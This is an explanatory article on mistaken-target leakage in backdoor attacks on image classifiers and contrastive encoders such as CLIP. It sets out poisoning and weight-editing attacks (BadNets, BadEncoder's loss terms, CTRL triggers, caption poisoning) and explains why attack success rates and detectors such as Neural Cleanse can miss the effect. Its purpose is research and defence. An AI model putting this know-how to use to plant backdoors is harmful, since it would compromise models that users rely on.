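# Mistaken-target leakage in backdoor attacks: why triggers push inputs into classes similar to the target

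## Backdoors, encoders and the classes a trigger can reach

Mistaken-target leakage is a side effect of backdoor attacks on machine-learning models. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data or weights so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model then returns the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. Leakage happens when the model assigns triggered inputs to other classes that resemble the target, and does so more often than an untampered model would. In one experiment, an attack with Rottweiler as its target class also made the model classify some triggered inputs as Dobermans.

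Triggers can be visible patches, faint pixel changes or everyday accessories such as glasses (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). The plainest example is still an early one, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put a backdoor in a system that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The team pasted a small sticker onto the signs in copies of training images, relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits, and trained the system on the originals and copies together. The backdoored system averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, so a buyer testing it on clean images would have noticed nothing. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed limits. When the team photographed a real stop sign near their office with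 a Post-it note on it, the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Encoders, and who picks the labels

The stop-sign attacker trained the whole system and knew all three of its classes, but many people build classifiers on an encoder that somebody else has already trained. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called its embedding. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a well-resourced provider who first pretrains the encoder on a very large set of unlabelled images. A user then runs a much smaller set of labelled images through it and trains a downstream classifier on the embeddings. In the paper's experiments, this classifier was a small network with two hidden layers, and a single encoder could serve one user sorting 43 kinds of traffic sign and another reading house numbers.

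Since the first stage has no labels, the training signal has to come from the images themselves. Contrastive learning is a common way to get one. SimCLR, the method that Jia and colleagues use as their example, takes a batch of N images and alters each of them twice, by random cropping, blurring and so on, which gives 2N views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and any other two views form a negative pair. For a positive pair (i, j) the loss is

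$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here each z is a vector that a small extra network computes from a view's embedding, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss falls when the two views of one image move together and when views of different images move apart. (Some related methods, BYOL among them, do the pulling without the explicit pushing.)

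OpenAI's CLIP applies the same idea to images and their captions. A batch of N matching pairs also yields N(N−1) mismatched pairs, and training raises the similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) points out that this loss gathers pairs with similar content into the same region of the embedding space. Pictures of Rottweilers and Dobermans can therefore end up near each other even if no label identifies both as dogs.

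An attacker can get into this process at more than one point. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, start with the data:

1. The attacker pastes the trigger onto pictures of one category, say Rottweilers, and leaves them on the web for someone to scrape.
2. The victim pretrains an encoder on the scraped images.
3. The victim trains a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of clean, labelled images.
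4. At test time the classifier works well on ordinary pictures, and tends to answer "Rottweiler" when the trigger is on them.

The attacker doesn't change any labels because there are none at the point of attack. Jia and colleagues consider a different attacker, who takes a finished encoder, alters its weights and republishes it.

In both cases the attacker's control over the model ends before anyone has decided what it will classify. Jia and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the downstream data or training. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defense for CLIP-style models, likewise assumes that the adversary "has no control over the downstream use case". CLIP may not need any downstream training. The user defines the label set by writing a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the classifier picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the image's.

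So the label that the attacker had in mind may not be on offer at all. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, give the example of a language model with a backdoor that makes any text containing the word "Trump" count as toxic. A user who adapts that model to sort news by topic has no class called "toxic", and the trigger still has to end up somewhere. Gu and colleagues had already run into a version of this. They retrained their three-class US sign detector for five classes of Swedish sign, using only clean Swedish images, and then tested it on stickered ones. Average accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for a network retrained from an honest US detector. (The US model underneath seems to have been a variant that sent stickered signs to a random wrong class, so this shows a trigger surviving a change of labels and says nothing about near misses.)

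An attacker who backdoors an encoder chooses where triggered inputs land in the embedding space, but someone else sets the class boundaries later. Suppose a trigger moves pictures close to those of Rottweilers. If the user's classes include a dozen breeds, some of those pictures may be classified as Dobermans. With a single "dog" class, they all get the same label, so there is no leakage. Leakage therefore depends on both the encoder and the label set, and the same backdoored encoder can show a lot of it in one task and none in another.

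### What the attack success rate counts

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model classifies as the target class. Papers usually report it with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) still uses these as its two standard metrics.

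Not all definitions limit the test to images "from other classes". *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) excludes test images that already belong to the target class, but the definitions in Abbasi and colleagues and in *BadEncoder* do not. This affects the clean baseline that Jia and colleagues report in *BadEncoder*. On a ten-class dataset with "truck" as the target, a classifier built on a clean encoder put 10.38% of triggered images in the truck class, which is about what the real trucks would contribute by themselves. With the backdoored encoder, the figure was 99.73%.

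A false positive (FP) is an input that the model wrongly assigns to a given class. Saha and colleagues report the number of false positives instead of a rate. In one of their runs, with BYOL pretraining and "goose" as the target, the clean model misclassified 10 triggered images as geese and the backdoored model misclassified 2,635. For the target class, FP and ASR give much the same information, but one can count false positives for any class, whereas ASR covers only the target class.

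A small confusion table with invented numbers illustrates the consequence. The target class is Rottweiler, and each row represents 100 triggered images from one true class.

| True class | Predicted Rottweiler | Predicted Doberman | Predicted teapot | Predicted true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 45 | 35 | 2 | 18 |
| Laptop | 40 | 20 | 6 | 34 |
| Ambulance | 35 | 23 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 120 | 78 | 12 | 90 |

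The ASR is 120 out of 300, or 40%. If the Doberman and teapot columns were swapped, so that 78 images came out as teapots and 12 as Dobermans, the model would have a quite different problem. The ASR would still be 40%, because Dobermans, teapots and correct answers all count as failures of the attack.

The columns show whether the model assigns a triggered image to the target class, a class similar to the target, an unrelated class, or its true class. Only the Doberman column can contain mistaken-target leakage, and some of its entries do not count. A clean model also makes mistakes, and it makes more of them when a patch covers part of the picture. Saha and colleagues found that, across ten target classes, pasting the trigger onto test images lowered the average accuracy of classifiers on a clean encoder from 49.9% to 47.0%. If a clean model would have called 5 of the 300 images Dobermans,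 the leakage is 73, not 78. A triggered photo of a real Doberman that the model labels "Doberman" has kept its true class, so it does not count either. Researchers also have to choose which classes are similar to Rottweiler before looking at the results, since otherwise they could count any common wrong class as similar.

Other measures in use do not separate these outcomes much better. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that keep their original class. ASR and robust accuracy sum to at most 1, and any shortfall combines the similar and the unrelated predictions. After defences, the sum was close to 1 on datasets with 10 and 43 classes, but for most combinations of attack and defence it fell well short on datasets with 100 and 200. A good part of that gap must be ordinary error rather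 than leakage, because an untampered network of the kind they used classified only 71% and 58% of clean images correctly in the two larger datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of classes, which makes the right answer harder to recover.

For attacks with no particular target, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) defines success as the fraction of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys, which again treats every wrong class alike. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) avoids labels altogether with a "backdoor z-score", which measures how similar the embeddings of two triggered images are. This suits an encoder that has no label set yet. The score can show that triggered images cluster together, but not whether they cluster near a particular class, such as Rottweilers, or far from any class.

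### Damage without a trigger

All four outcomes concern inputs that carry the trigger. A backdoor can also change what happens to inputs without it, a separate effect called neighbourhood drift. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a text-to-image model whose text encoder had a backdoor for black-and-white style, activated by a trigger in the prompt. When given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, the model produced a colour picture, because the attack had damaged the encoder's handling of the concept it targeted.

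In the dog example, leakage occurs when a triggered goose is classified as a Doberman. Drift occurs when a backdoored model classifies an ordinary photo of a Doberman, with no trigger, as a Rottweiler, although a clean model gets it right. Leakage is a problem whenever someone uses the trigger, while drift affects ordinary users even if no one does. The two may well share a cause in how the encoder arranges similar concepts, but finding one is not evidence of the other. Testing for them takes different inputs, and ASR doesn't measure either.

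### What a defender can miss

ASR understates what the trigger does. In the table, the trigger sends 40% of images to the target and a further 26% to its lookalike, but ASR counts only the first group. An attacker who specifically wanted Rottweilers may see the second group as failures, but for anyone relying on the classifier, a goose labelled as a Doberman is as wrong as one labelled as a Rottweiler. ASR can also make a defence look better than it is. If a repair moved all 120 Rottweiler predictions to Doberman, the ASR would drop to zero without correcting a single label. How much this matters depends on the attack. When the ASR is already 99.73%, very few images remain that could leak into a similar class.

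Detection has a related problem, because some detectors look for one odd class. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds a small pattern for each label that pushes clean inputs into that label, and flags a label whose pattern is abnormally small. Each label's score is the distance of its pattern size from the median, divided by 1.482 times the median absolute deviation, and a score above 2 counts as suspicious. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) notes that the method assumes only one label is under attack. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) proves that with two classes the score is always 0.67, whether or not there is a backdoor. Two values are always equally far from their median, so the distance and the deviation cancel and leave 1/1.482.

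Leakage could plausibly cause the same trouble in a small label set. In a made-up example, if one of five labels is a dog breed and the pattern sizes are 10, 58, 60, 62 and 64, the dog scores about 17 and the detector catches it. If three of the five are dog breeds, all easy to reach with the trigger, the sizes might be 10, 12, 14, 60 and 62. The median is then 14, the median deviation is 4, and the smallest pattern scores only 0.67, so the detector misses it. Three breeds would barely move the median among a thousand classes, so this is mainly a concern for small label sets with several closely related classes. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the classifiers that Jia and colleagues had backdoored, but with success rates that high, leakage is unlikely to be the reason.

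### Names for the effect

This leakage has no settled name. Saha and colleagues only remark that "semantically similar classes" also show high false positives. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses "inter-class poison transferability" for a slightly different effect, in which poisoning one set of classes makes the attack work better on another set. "Backdoor complications", from Zhang and colleagues, covers any harm to a downstream task that the attacker was not targeting, whether or not the classes involved are similar. Chen and Zhu's "semantic drift" is neighbourhood drift and involves no trigger. Work on poisoning text-to-image models uses "bleed-through" for damage to one concept that spreads to related ones, which is also closer to drift than to leakage.

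## The Rottweiler experiment: a trigger aimed at one dog breed and predicted as others

The Doberman result comes from a single run that Saha and colleagues added when they revised their 2021 paper in 2022. Most of their other tests use ImageNet-100, a random 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, because pretraining encoders takes a lot of computation. For this run they used ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training photos. About 120 of those classes are dog breeds, so a trigger aimed at one breed could push images into many similar classes.

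### What they did and found

The trigger was a small square of blurred colour, made by enlarging a random grid of 4 by 4 coloured pixels. The team pasted it at a random spot on every Rottweiler photo in the training set, about 1,300 photos or 0.1% of the data. They pretrained an encoder on the whole set with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that compares each image with a long queue of earlier ones. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings using 1% of the labels, which is about 13 photos per class. (They write that these labelled photos were distinct from the poisoned ones, which is hard to square with poisoning every Rottweiler. They may have held a few back, or used unpatched copies.)

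For comparison, the team built a second model in the same way from unpoisoned data. They ran both models on the 50,000 photos in the ImageNet validation set, 50 per class, first without the trigger and then with it on every photo.

| Model and test photos | Accuracy | Photos wrongly predicted as Rottweiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 29.97% | 111 |
| Clean model, trigger | 25.07% | 52 |
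| Backdoored model, no trigger | 29.67% | 94 |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 19.47% | 1,013 |

Both classifiers are poor even without an attack, which isn't surprising with 13 labelled photos per class. The backdoor clearly works, since the trigger produces about 20 times as many false Rottweilers in the backdoored model as in the clean one. But those 1,013 false Rottweilers are only 2% of the photos that show something else, and the backdoored model assigned the other 98% to other classes. By the usual measure, this is a weak attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) later reported success rates of at least 99%.

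Saha and colleagues also checked which classes had the most false positives when the trigger was present. The top five were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. All five are dog breeds, but the team had put the trigger only on images of Rottweilers.

It's unclear whether that list runs from most false positives to fewest, which affects how much we can conclude from it. If it does, the attack's own target came fifth, behind four breeds that the attacker never touched. The list isn't alphabetical, and a list of cats in the paper's next paragraph does run from most to fewest. But Saha and colleagues give no count for any breed except Rottweiler, in the paper or its supplement, and fifth place would be out of line with their earlier results. In the 2021 version, they compared the target's false positives with those of the highest-scoring class on ImageNet-100.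 With MoCo v2, the target came first in 14 of 15 tests. The exception was an attack on "ambulance", where another class had about 128 false positives to the target's 77.

### Where the extra mistakes went

The paper doesn't include the number of extra errors that went to classes other than Rottweiler, but it can be calculated from the paper's table. With the trigger on every photo, the clean model got 37,465 of the 50,000 wrong and the backdoored model got 40,265 wrong, a difference of 2,800. The number of photos misclassified as Rottweilers rose from 52 to 1,013, which accounts for 961 of the extra errors. The remaining 1,839, about two thirds, went to other classes.

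The backdoored model was also slightly worse on ordinary photos, so some of this difference may have nothing to do with the trigger. One can correct for that by asking how much harm the trigger did to each model:

| Change when the trigger is added | All errors | False Rottweilers | Errors in other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | +2,450 | −59 | +2,509 |
| Backdoored model | +5,100 | +919 | +4,181 |
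| Difference | 2,650 | 978 | 1,672 |

The correction changes little. Other classes still receive 63% of the additional errors.

The 1,672 or 1,839 errors are net figures for 999 classes, so they can't all be counted as leakage. Most of those classes look nothing like a Rottweiler, and large shifts between them could cancel out. If the list of breeds is in descending order, the four other dogs each had at least 1,013 false positives, or at least 4,052 together. Unless the clean model already had more than 2,200 in those four classes, which would be a lot given its average of about 37 per class, they gained more than 1,839 and the remaining classes lost predictions. If Rottweiler came first instead, the other breeds could each have had far fewer, and much of the increase could be spread thinly over hundreds of unrelated classes.

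### The missing clean baseline

Saha and colleagues don't report how often the clean model predicted those other four breeds, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Without those counts, we can't tell how many of the false Doberman predictions the backdoor caused.

In this experiment, the patch alone roughly halved the number of images that the clean model mistook for Rottweilers and added about 2,500 errors in other classes. Some of those errors may have been images mistaken for Dobermans.

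Dog breeds are also easy to confuse. The validation set contains roughly 6,000 dog photos, and a classifier trained on 13 examples of each breed will get many of them wrong. Saha and colleagues don't report what the photos labelled as Dobermans showed. If most showed miniature pinschers, the result would be much less striking than if they showed unrelated objects such as teapots and ambulances.

Still, the list is hard to dismiss. If every class were equally likely to appear in it, the chance that the other four would all be dogs would be about 1 in 5,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because some classes collect more errors than others and similar classes may well collect them together. But ordinary confusion between breeds would have to be severe to produce counts near Rottweiler's. A thousand images wrongly classified as Dobermans would equal about a sixth of all the dog photos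 in the test. If the list is in descending order, each of four breeds had at least that many errors, which would be very difficult to explain without the backdoor.

Leakage is therefore the most likely explanation for at least part of the result. The experiment can't provide a mistaken-target rate, because that requires counts for the similar breeds from both models.

### The same target among a hundred classes

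The ImageNet-100 tests look quite different. There the team poisoned half the photos of the target class, about 650 or 0.5% of the data, and tested on 5,000 validation photos. They repeated this for ten targets, including a laptop, a goose and a pirate ship, each with its own trigger. From the individual results that Saha and colleagues give for MoCo v2 with 1% of the labels, the backdoored models made an average of 222 more errors on triggered photos than the clean model. False positives for the target rose by 432. (The paper's own averages give 225 and 438, but its clean false-positive average doesn't match the rows above it.)

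The target gained more than the total increase in errors, so the other classes must have lost about 210 errors between them. This is possible because the clean model already got more than half the photos wrong. If the clean model mistakes a laptop for a modem and the backdoored model mistakes it for a goose, the goose class gains an error and the modem class loses one, so the total doesn't change. On average, then, these attacks moved mistakes from the other classes to the target.

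Rottweiler was the only exception among the ten. It produced 564 more errors but only 433 more false Rottweilers, so other classes gained 131 false predictions. This gain disappears when the conditions change, which makes it weak evidence that the trigger pushed images towards other dog breeds. Some of the 131 could still be other dogs, since a random tenth of ImageNet's classes would include about a dozen breeds. The next table repeats the calculation for every MoCo v2 test with Rottweiler as the target, using the figures from both versions of the paper.

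| Dataset and share poisoned | Labels used for the classifier | Extra errors | Extra false Rottweilers | Change in other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | 1% | 564 | 433 | +131 |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | 10% | 769 | 1,285 | −516 |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | 100% | 949 | 1,253 | −304 |
| ImageNet-100, 1% | 1% | 1,235 | 2,091 | −856 |
| ImageNet-100, 1% | 100% | 2,398 | 3,427 | −1,029 |
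| ImageNet-1k, 0.1% | 1% | 2,800 | 961 | +1,839 |

The ImageNet-1k test used ten times as many photos as the others, so its counts aren't directly comparable with theirs. Only the sign in the last column matters. A negative number means the total gives no evidence of leakage, though larger losses elsewhere could hide leakage into a few similar breeds.

The first two rows differ in how many labels the classifier had. With ten times as many labels, false Rottweilers rose from 458 to 1,310, and the other classes lost errors instead of gaining them. The poisoning was the same in both tests, so the extra labels seem to be why the classifier put more of the triggered photos in the target class. This suggests that some of the spread in the ImageNet-1k experiment came from the small number of labelled examples. With more labels, the same encoder might lead to more false Rottweilers and fewer false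 Dobermans.

### Why the two datasets disagree

The obvious explanation is the number of similar labels. ImageNet-1k offers a triggered photo about 120 dog breeds, and ImageNet-100 perhaps a dozen.

The ImageNet-1k attack also poisoned a share of the data five to ten times smaller than the ImageNet-100 attacks did. But it poisoned as many photos as the strongest of them, since both put the trigger on all 1,300 or so Rottweilers. The fourth and sixth rows are therefore the closest match, with the same target, the same trigger, about the same number of poisoned photos and about 13 labelled photos per class. The backdoored model labelled 43% of the other triggered photos as Rottweilers on ImageNet-100, but only 2% on ImageNet-1k.

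Even this match can't separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the share of poison. The ImageNet-1k encoder trained on ten times as many photos without the trigger, which may have weakened the link between trigger and target. Saha and colleagues didn't test this, but one could fit classifiers with different label sets on the ImageNet-1k encoder, for example one that keeps every breed and one that merges them into a single "dog" class. If photos labelled as Dobermans by the first were classified as dogs by the second, the label set would explain much of the spread.

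The choice of target also matters. Rottweiler has many close relatives in ImageNet-1k, while gas mask and pirate ship have few. The paper reports only one single-class attack on ImageNet-1k, so the Rottweiler result can't be compared with an attack on a class that has few relatives. The paper also doesn't report repeats of the Rottweiler run, which would show how much the counts vary by chance.

### A trigger that does damage without a target

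Another problem with the Rottweiler experiments involves the trigger. The team numbered their ten triggers from 10 to 19 and always used trigger 10 for Rottweiler. They also tested five of the triggers in an attack with no target, which aimed only to make the model less accurate when the trigger appeared. For this attack, they pasted the trigger on a random 5% of ImageNet-100 photos from all classes.

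Four of the triggers had little or moderate effect, reducing accuracy on triggered photos by at most about 4 points compared with the clean model. Trigger 10 reduced it by almost 16 points, from 46.46% to 30.60%, or 793 extra errors in 5,000 photos. Those errors could not be near a target class because there was none.

Trigger 10 therefore seems to disrupt an encoder that has learned to recognise it unusually well, whatever the target. This general damage could account for some of the 1,839 extra errors on ImageNet-1k, and could also explain why Rottweiler was the exception among the ten ImageNet-100 targets. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack without a target used about 6,500 poisoned photos and spread them over many classes. But the team never paired Rottweiler with another trigger, or trigger 10 with another target, so their results can't separate the trigger's effect from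 the target's.

Results from other pretraining methods give more reason to be careful with these totals. RotNet is an older method that trains a model to predict how far a photo has been rotated. With "tabby cat" as the target and 10% of the labels, the backdoored RotNet model made 671 more errors on triggered photos than the clean one, but none of its errors were false "tabby cat" predictions. With BYOL and "vacuum cleaner" as the target, other classes gained 408 errors, even though few things seem likely to be confused with a vacuum cleaner.

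The most extreme case is MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls each image towards its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. When Saha and colleagues attacked it with Rottweiler as the target, using 0.5% poison and 1% of the labels, accuracy on triggered photos fell from 53.92% to 38.84%, which is 754 extra errors. False Rottweilers went from 15 to 14, so the extra errors were all predictions of other classes, and the attack success rate alone would not reveal them.

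If the model classified those 754 photos as other dogs, this would be a near-perfect example of leakage, because the trigger would have pushed photos into similar classes and none into the target itself. But the tabby attack on MSF had almost the same result, with 786 extra errors and only 32 extra false tabbies, even though a random hundred ImageNet classes would contain only about one other cat. Either one cat class absorbed many of those photos, or the trigger scattered them among unrelated classes. The published counts don't show which.

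The list of dog breeds therefore matters more than the arithmetic. A rise in errors outside the target class shows only that leakage is possible. Showing that similar classes are involved requires the names of the classes, which Saha and colleagues give only for ImageNet-1k.

### Ten kinds of cat

Saha and colleagues reasoned that if a trigger aimed at one dog breed also causes predictions of other breeds, an attacker might be able to target a whole group of classes on purpose. They tested this on ImageNet-1k with ten cat classes, chosen using WordNet, a database that arranges words into a hierarchy of meanings. The classes were Persian, Siamese, tabby, tiger and Egyptian cats, plus cougar, tiger, lynx, snow leopard and jaguar. They put the trigger on a tenth of the photos in each class, so poisoned photos still made up 0.1% of the data.

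With the trigger present, five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats. Egyptian cat led with 1,538, followed by tabby with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The team had poisoned all three classes as part of a ten-target attack, so these predictions hit intended targets and can't be leakage, even though they resemble the Rottweiler result.

The counts show that false positives can be spread unevenly across a group of targets. Each cat class had the same proportion of poisoned photos, yet Egyptian cat received two and a half times as many false positives as tabby, and at least five of the ten poisoned classes didn't reach the top ten. Egyptian cat also had more false positives than Rottweiler did in the other experiment, with only about a tenth as many poisoned photos. One plausible reason is that the encoder linked the trigger to something several cats have in common, so that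 poisoning one class also increased false positives for the others. It's also possible that this classifier overuses the Egyptian cat label even without poisoning, but again there is no clean baseline to check.

The attack left three kinds of cat in ImageNet-1k unpoisoned: the leopard, the lion and the cheetah. More false positives in those classes than a clean model produces would be evidence of leakage out of the group. Saha and colleagues name only the top three classes, so the two unnamed cats in the top ten could be two of these three or two more of the targets.

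## How a trigger is tied to a target inside an encoder, and why it misses towards similar classes

The Rottweiler counts suggest that some triggered photos were classified as other dog breeds. The cause is most likely in the encoder. If an attack places triggered images slightly off target in the embedding space, a classifier may label them as a neighbouring class.

This can happen whether the attacker alters a finished encoder or poisons its training data, but the two methods tie the trigger to the target differently.

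### Altering a finished encoder

In BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, the attacker starts with a clean encoder f, a trigger e, a large set D of unlabelled images and a reference image r, which is an ordinary picture of the target class. The attack copies the encoder and adjusts the copy, f′, to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. For one trigger and one reference image, they are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

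$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here x ⊕ e is image x with the trigger on it, and s is cosine similarity. Because of the minus signs, each loss falls as its two embeddings become more similar.

L₀ and L₁ make up the effectiveness loss. L₀ is low when every picture with the trigger gets almost the same embedding as the reference image. L₁ is low when the reference image keeps the embedding the clean encoder gave it. Without L₁, the encoder could match these embeddings by changing the reference image's, and the shared embedding might be one that no classifier would treat as the target class. L₂, the utility loss, is low when pictures without the trigger keep their old embeddings, so that classifiers built on the encoder stay accurate.

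Jia and colleagues left out each loss in turn. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and a downstream classifier for STL10, a similar set. The target class was "truck".

| Loss left out | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The attack fails without the utility loss, even though that loss is only there to protect clean accuracy. According to the paper, the damaged classifier no longer recognises the reference image as a truck. Triggered pictures may still land next to the reference image, but this no longer gets them classified as trucks.

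The same thing happened with different reference images. The team downloaded three photos of trucks and ran the attack with each. The first gave the 99.73% in the table, the second 11.64% and the third 0.23%. The classifier had recognised the first photo as a truck and misclassified the other two.

With a clean encoder, the success rate was about 10% because the test included real trucks. Here it was 0.23%, or about 18 of 8,000 triggered images, so nearly all the real trucks had lost their label as well. The trigger was evidently working and had moved almost every image to a place that the classifier assigned to some other class. The paper doesn't name that class. If it was "car", which seems a reasonable guess for a misread photo of a truck, then leakage was almost complete even though the attack's measured success rate was close to zero.

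With all three photos as references, the success rate was 99.24%. Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference is enough. Averaging may also have helped, since three truck photos that are off-centre in different directions average out closer to the middle of the class.

### Control over the embedding, hope for the label

Carlini and Terzis explain in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that in ordinary supervised training, an attacker can attach a wrong label to an image and the model will learn it. With a contrastive encoder, the attacker can only try to control the embedding "and then hope" that a later classifier gives it the wrong label.

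Even the embedding is not fully under the attacker's control. Their attack on CLIP pairs triggered images with captions that mention the target. Training can then bring an image and its caption together by moving the image's embedding, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's. They use many different captions to make the second harder. For the target "basketball", one caption they found described a hoop without a net on the side of a rural home. Most captions fit the target better than that, and the attack still works. But the trigger ends up tied to what the captions describe on average, which may not be quite the centre of the class.

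The label also depends on the classifier. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work when CLIP chose the closest class sentence but fail when they trained a linear classifier on the same encoder, and they don't know why.

The attacker can rely on inputs with similar embeddings usually belonging to the same class. On clean ImageNet photos, the more similar two embeddings were, the more likely the photos were to share a class. Because this is a matter of degree, an embedding only fairly close to the target has a fair chance of belonging to another class.

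### The cross term in poisoned training

Li and colleagues instead poison the training data, with a method called CTRL. As in the Rottweiler attack, they put the trigger only on target-class images. Random cropping often cuts off a patch like the one Saha and colleagues used, so CTRL spreads a faint repeating pattern over the whole image. The pattern survives almost any crop. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and SimCLR as the training method, CTRL had a success rate of 85.3%, compared with 33.2% for the patch.

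They explain the attack with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a triggered picture is a blend of the picture's own embedding and one for the trigger:

$$f(x \oplus e) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(e)$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the blend. Contrastive training tries to raise the similarity between two altered views of the poisoned picture. With a plus sign marking the second view, that similarity is

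$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) \;+\; \alpha^2 f(e)^\top f(e^+) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(e^+) + f(e)^\top f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term compares the picture's content in one view with its content in the other, and the second compares the trigger with itself. An encoder can make both of these large without connecting the trigger to anything. The last term, the cross term, compares the content of each view with the trigger in the other, and it is large only if the trigger and the content have similar embeddings. Since the poisoned pictures all show the target class, raising the cross term moves the trigger's embedding closer to the embeddings of that class.

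With α at 0.5, the cross term has half the weight. The similarity of the two views is at most 0.5 if the trigger and the content are at right angles, but can reach 1 if they point the same way. With α at 0.1 or 0.9, the cross term has only 18% of the weight, so linking the trigger to the content raises the similarity much less.

Part of the model's conclusion is already in its assumptions. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so two views with the same blend of content and trigger have a similarity of 1 whether or not the trigger resembles the content. The argument works better if the views contain different amounts of trigger, which random alterations can easily cause. If one view is a 70/30 blend of content and trigger, the other is 30/70, and content and trigger are at right angles, the cosine between the views is 0.72. Bringing content and trigger into the same direction raises it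 to 1.

The algebra also applies to classes similar to the target. If training has pulled the trigger's embedding close to those of Rottweilers, and Dobermans lie close to Rottweilers, the trigger must be fairly close to Dobermans as well. Li and colleagues leave this out because the next step of their proof assumes that embeddings of pictures from different classes are at right angles on average. That assumption is reasonable for classes as different as geese and laptops, but it is a poor approximation for Rottweilers and Dobermans because they look alike.

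### Triggers that are too faint or too strong

The next step gives a lower bound on the similarity between a triggered picture from another class and an ordinary picture of the target class. On average, it is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε measures how far the trained encoder falls short of giving both views of a picture the same embedding. With ε at 0.02, the bound is 0.48 when α is 0.5, rises to 0.80 when α is 0.9, and drops to −0.01 when α is 0.99. A lower bound can fall while the thing it bounds stays high, so the proof alone doesn't establish that strong triggers weaken the link.

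Li and colleagues took 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, found the 100 clean pictures nearest to each in the embedding space, and calculated the share that belonged to the target class, which they call the entanglement ratio. As they made the trigger stronger, this ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed a similar pattern but started to fall later. They suggest the delay occurs because a classifier assigns a whole region to each class, so triggered pictures can move some distance from the real target pictures before they cross a boundary.

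In a later paper, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, the same team (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of a picture's original content survives in its embedding once the trigger is added. The amount fell steadily as the trigger grew stronger, and the attack worked best when some content was left. If the trigger is faint, the encoder is unlikely to learn it, and the poisoned pictures share only their ordinary content. If it is very strong, it drowns out the dogs or trucks in the poisoned pictures, which then resemble each other but lose their connection to the target class.

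In these tests the trigger had the same strength in training and at test time. In the earlier paper, the team kept the training trigger fixed and strengthened only the test trigger, from 50 to 250 on their scale, and the success rate rose from 36% to 99%. The harm from a strong trigger therefore seems to come mostly from training, although the tests that used the same strength for both went to higher strengths.

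Neither paper reports which classes the triggered pictures went to as the success rate dropped. Pictures with a very faint trigger would probably keep their true class. A very strong trigger might put pictures in a cluster of their own, which could get almost any label. Leakage into similar classes should be greatest when the attack partly succeeds and many pictures come near the target without reaching it.

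Contrastive learning also works against the attacker by pushing different pictures apart, including the poisoned ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, give this as one reason why triggered pictures often fail to gather tightly around the target. Throughout training, they compared the average embedding of triggered pictures with the average for the target class. The similarity stayed low for both CTRL and the patch, whose success rates on CIFAR-10 were 32% and 21%. It stayed high for their own attack, which designs the trigger for that purpose, and the success rate was 91%. (The 32% for CTRL is far below the 85.3% its inventors reported for the same dataset and training method. Different trigger strengths might explain this, given how much the strength matters.)

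### The test with the trigger in one view

Saha and colleagues considered and tested a simpler explanation of how poisoned training works. Random cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in one view of a Rottweiler photo and removes it from the other. Training then pulls the view with the trigger towards the view that shows only the dog, which might be enough to tie the trigger to the dog.

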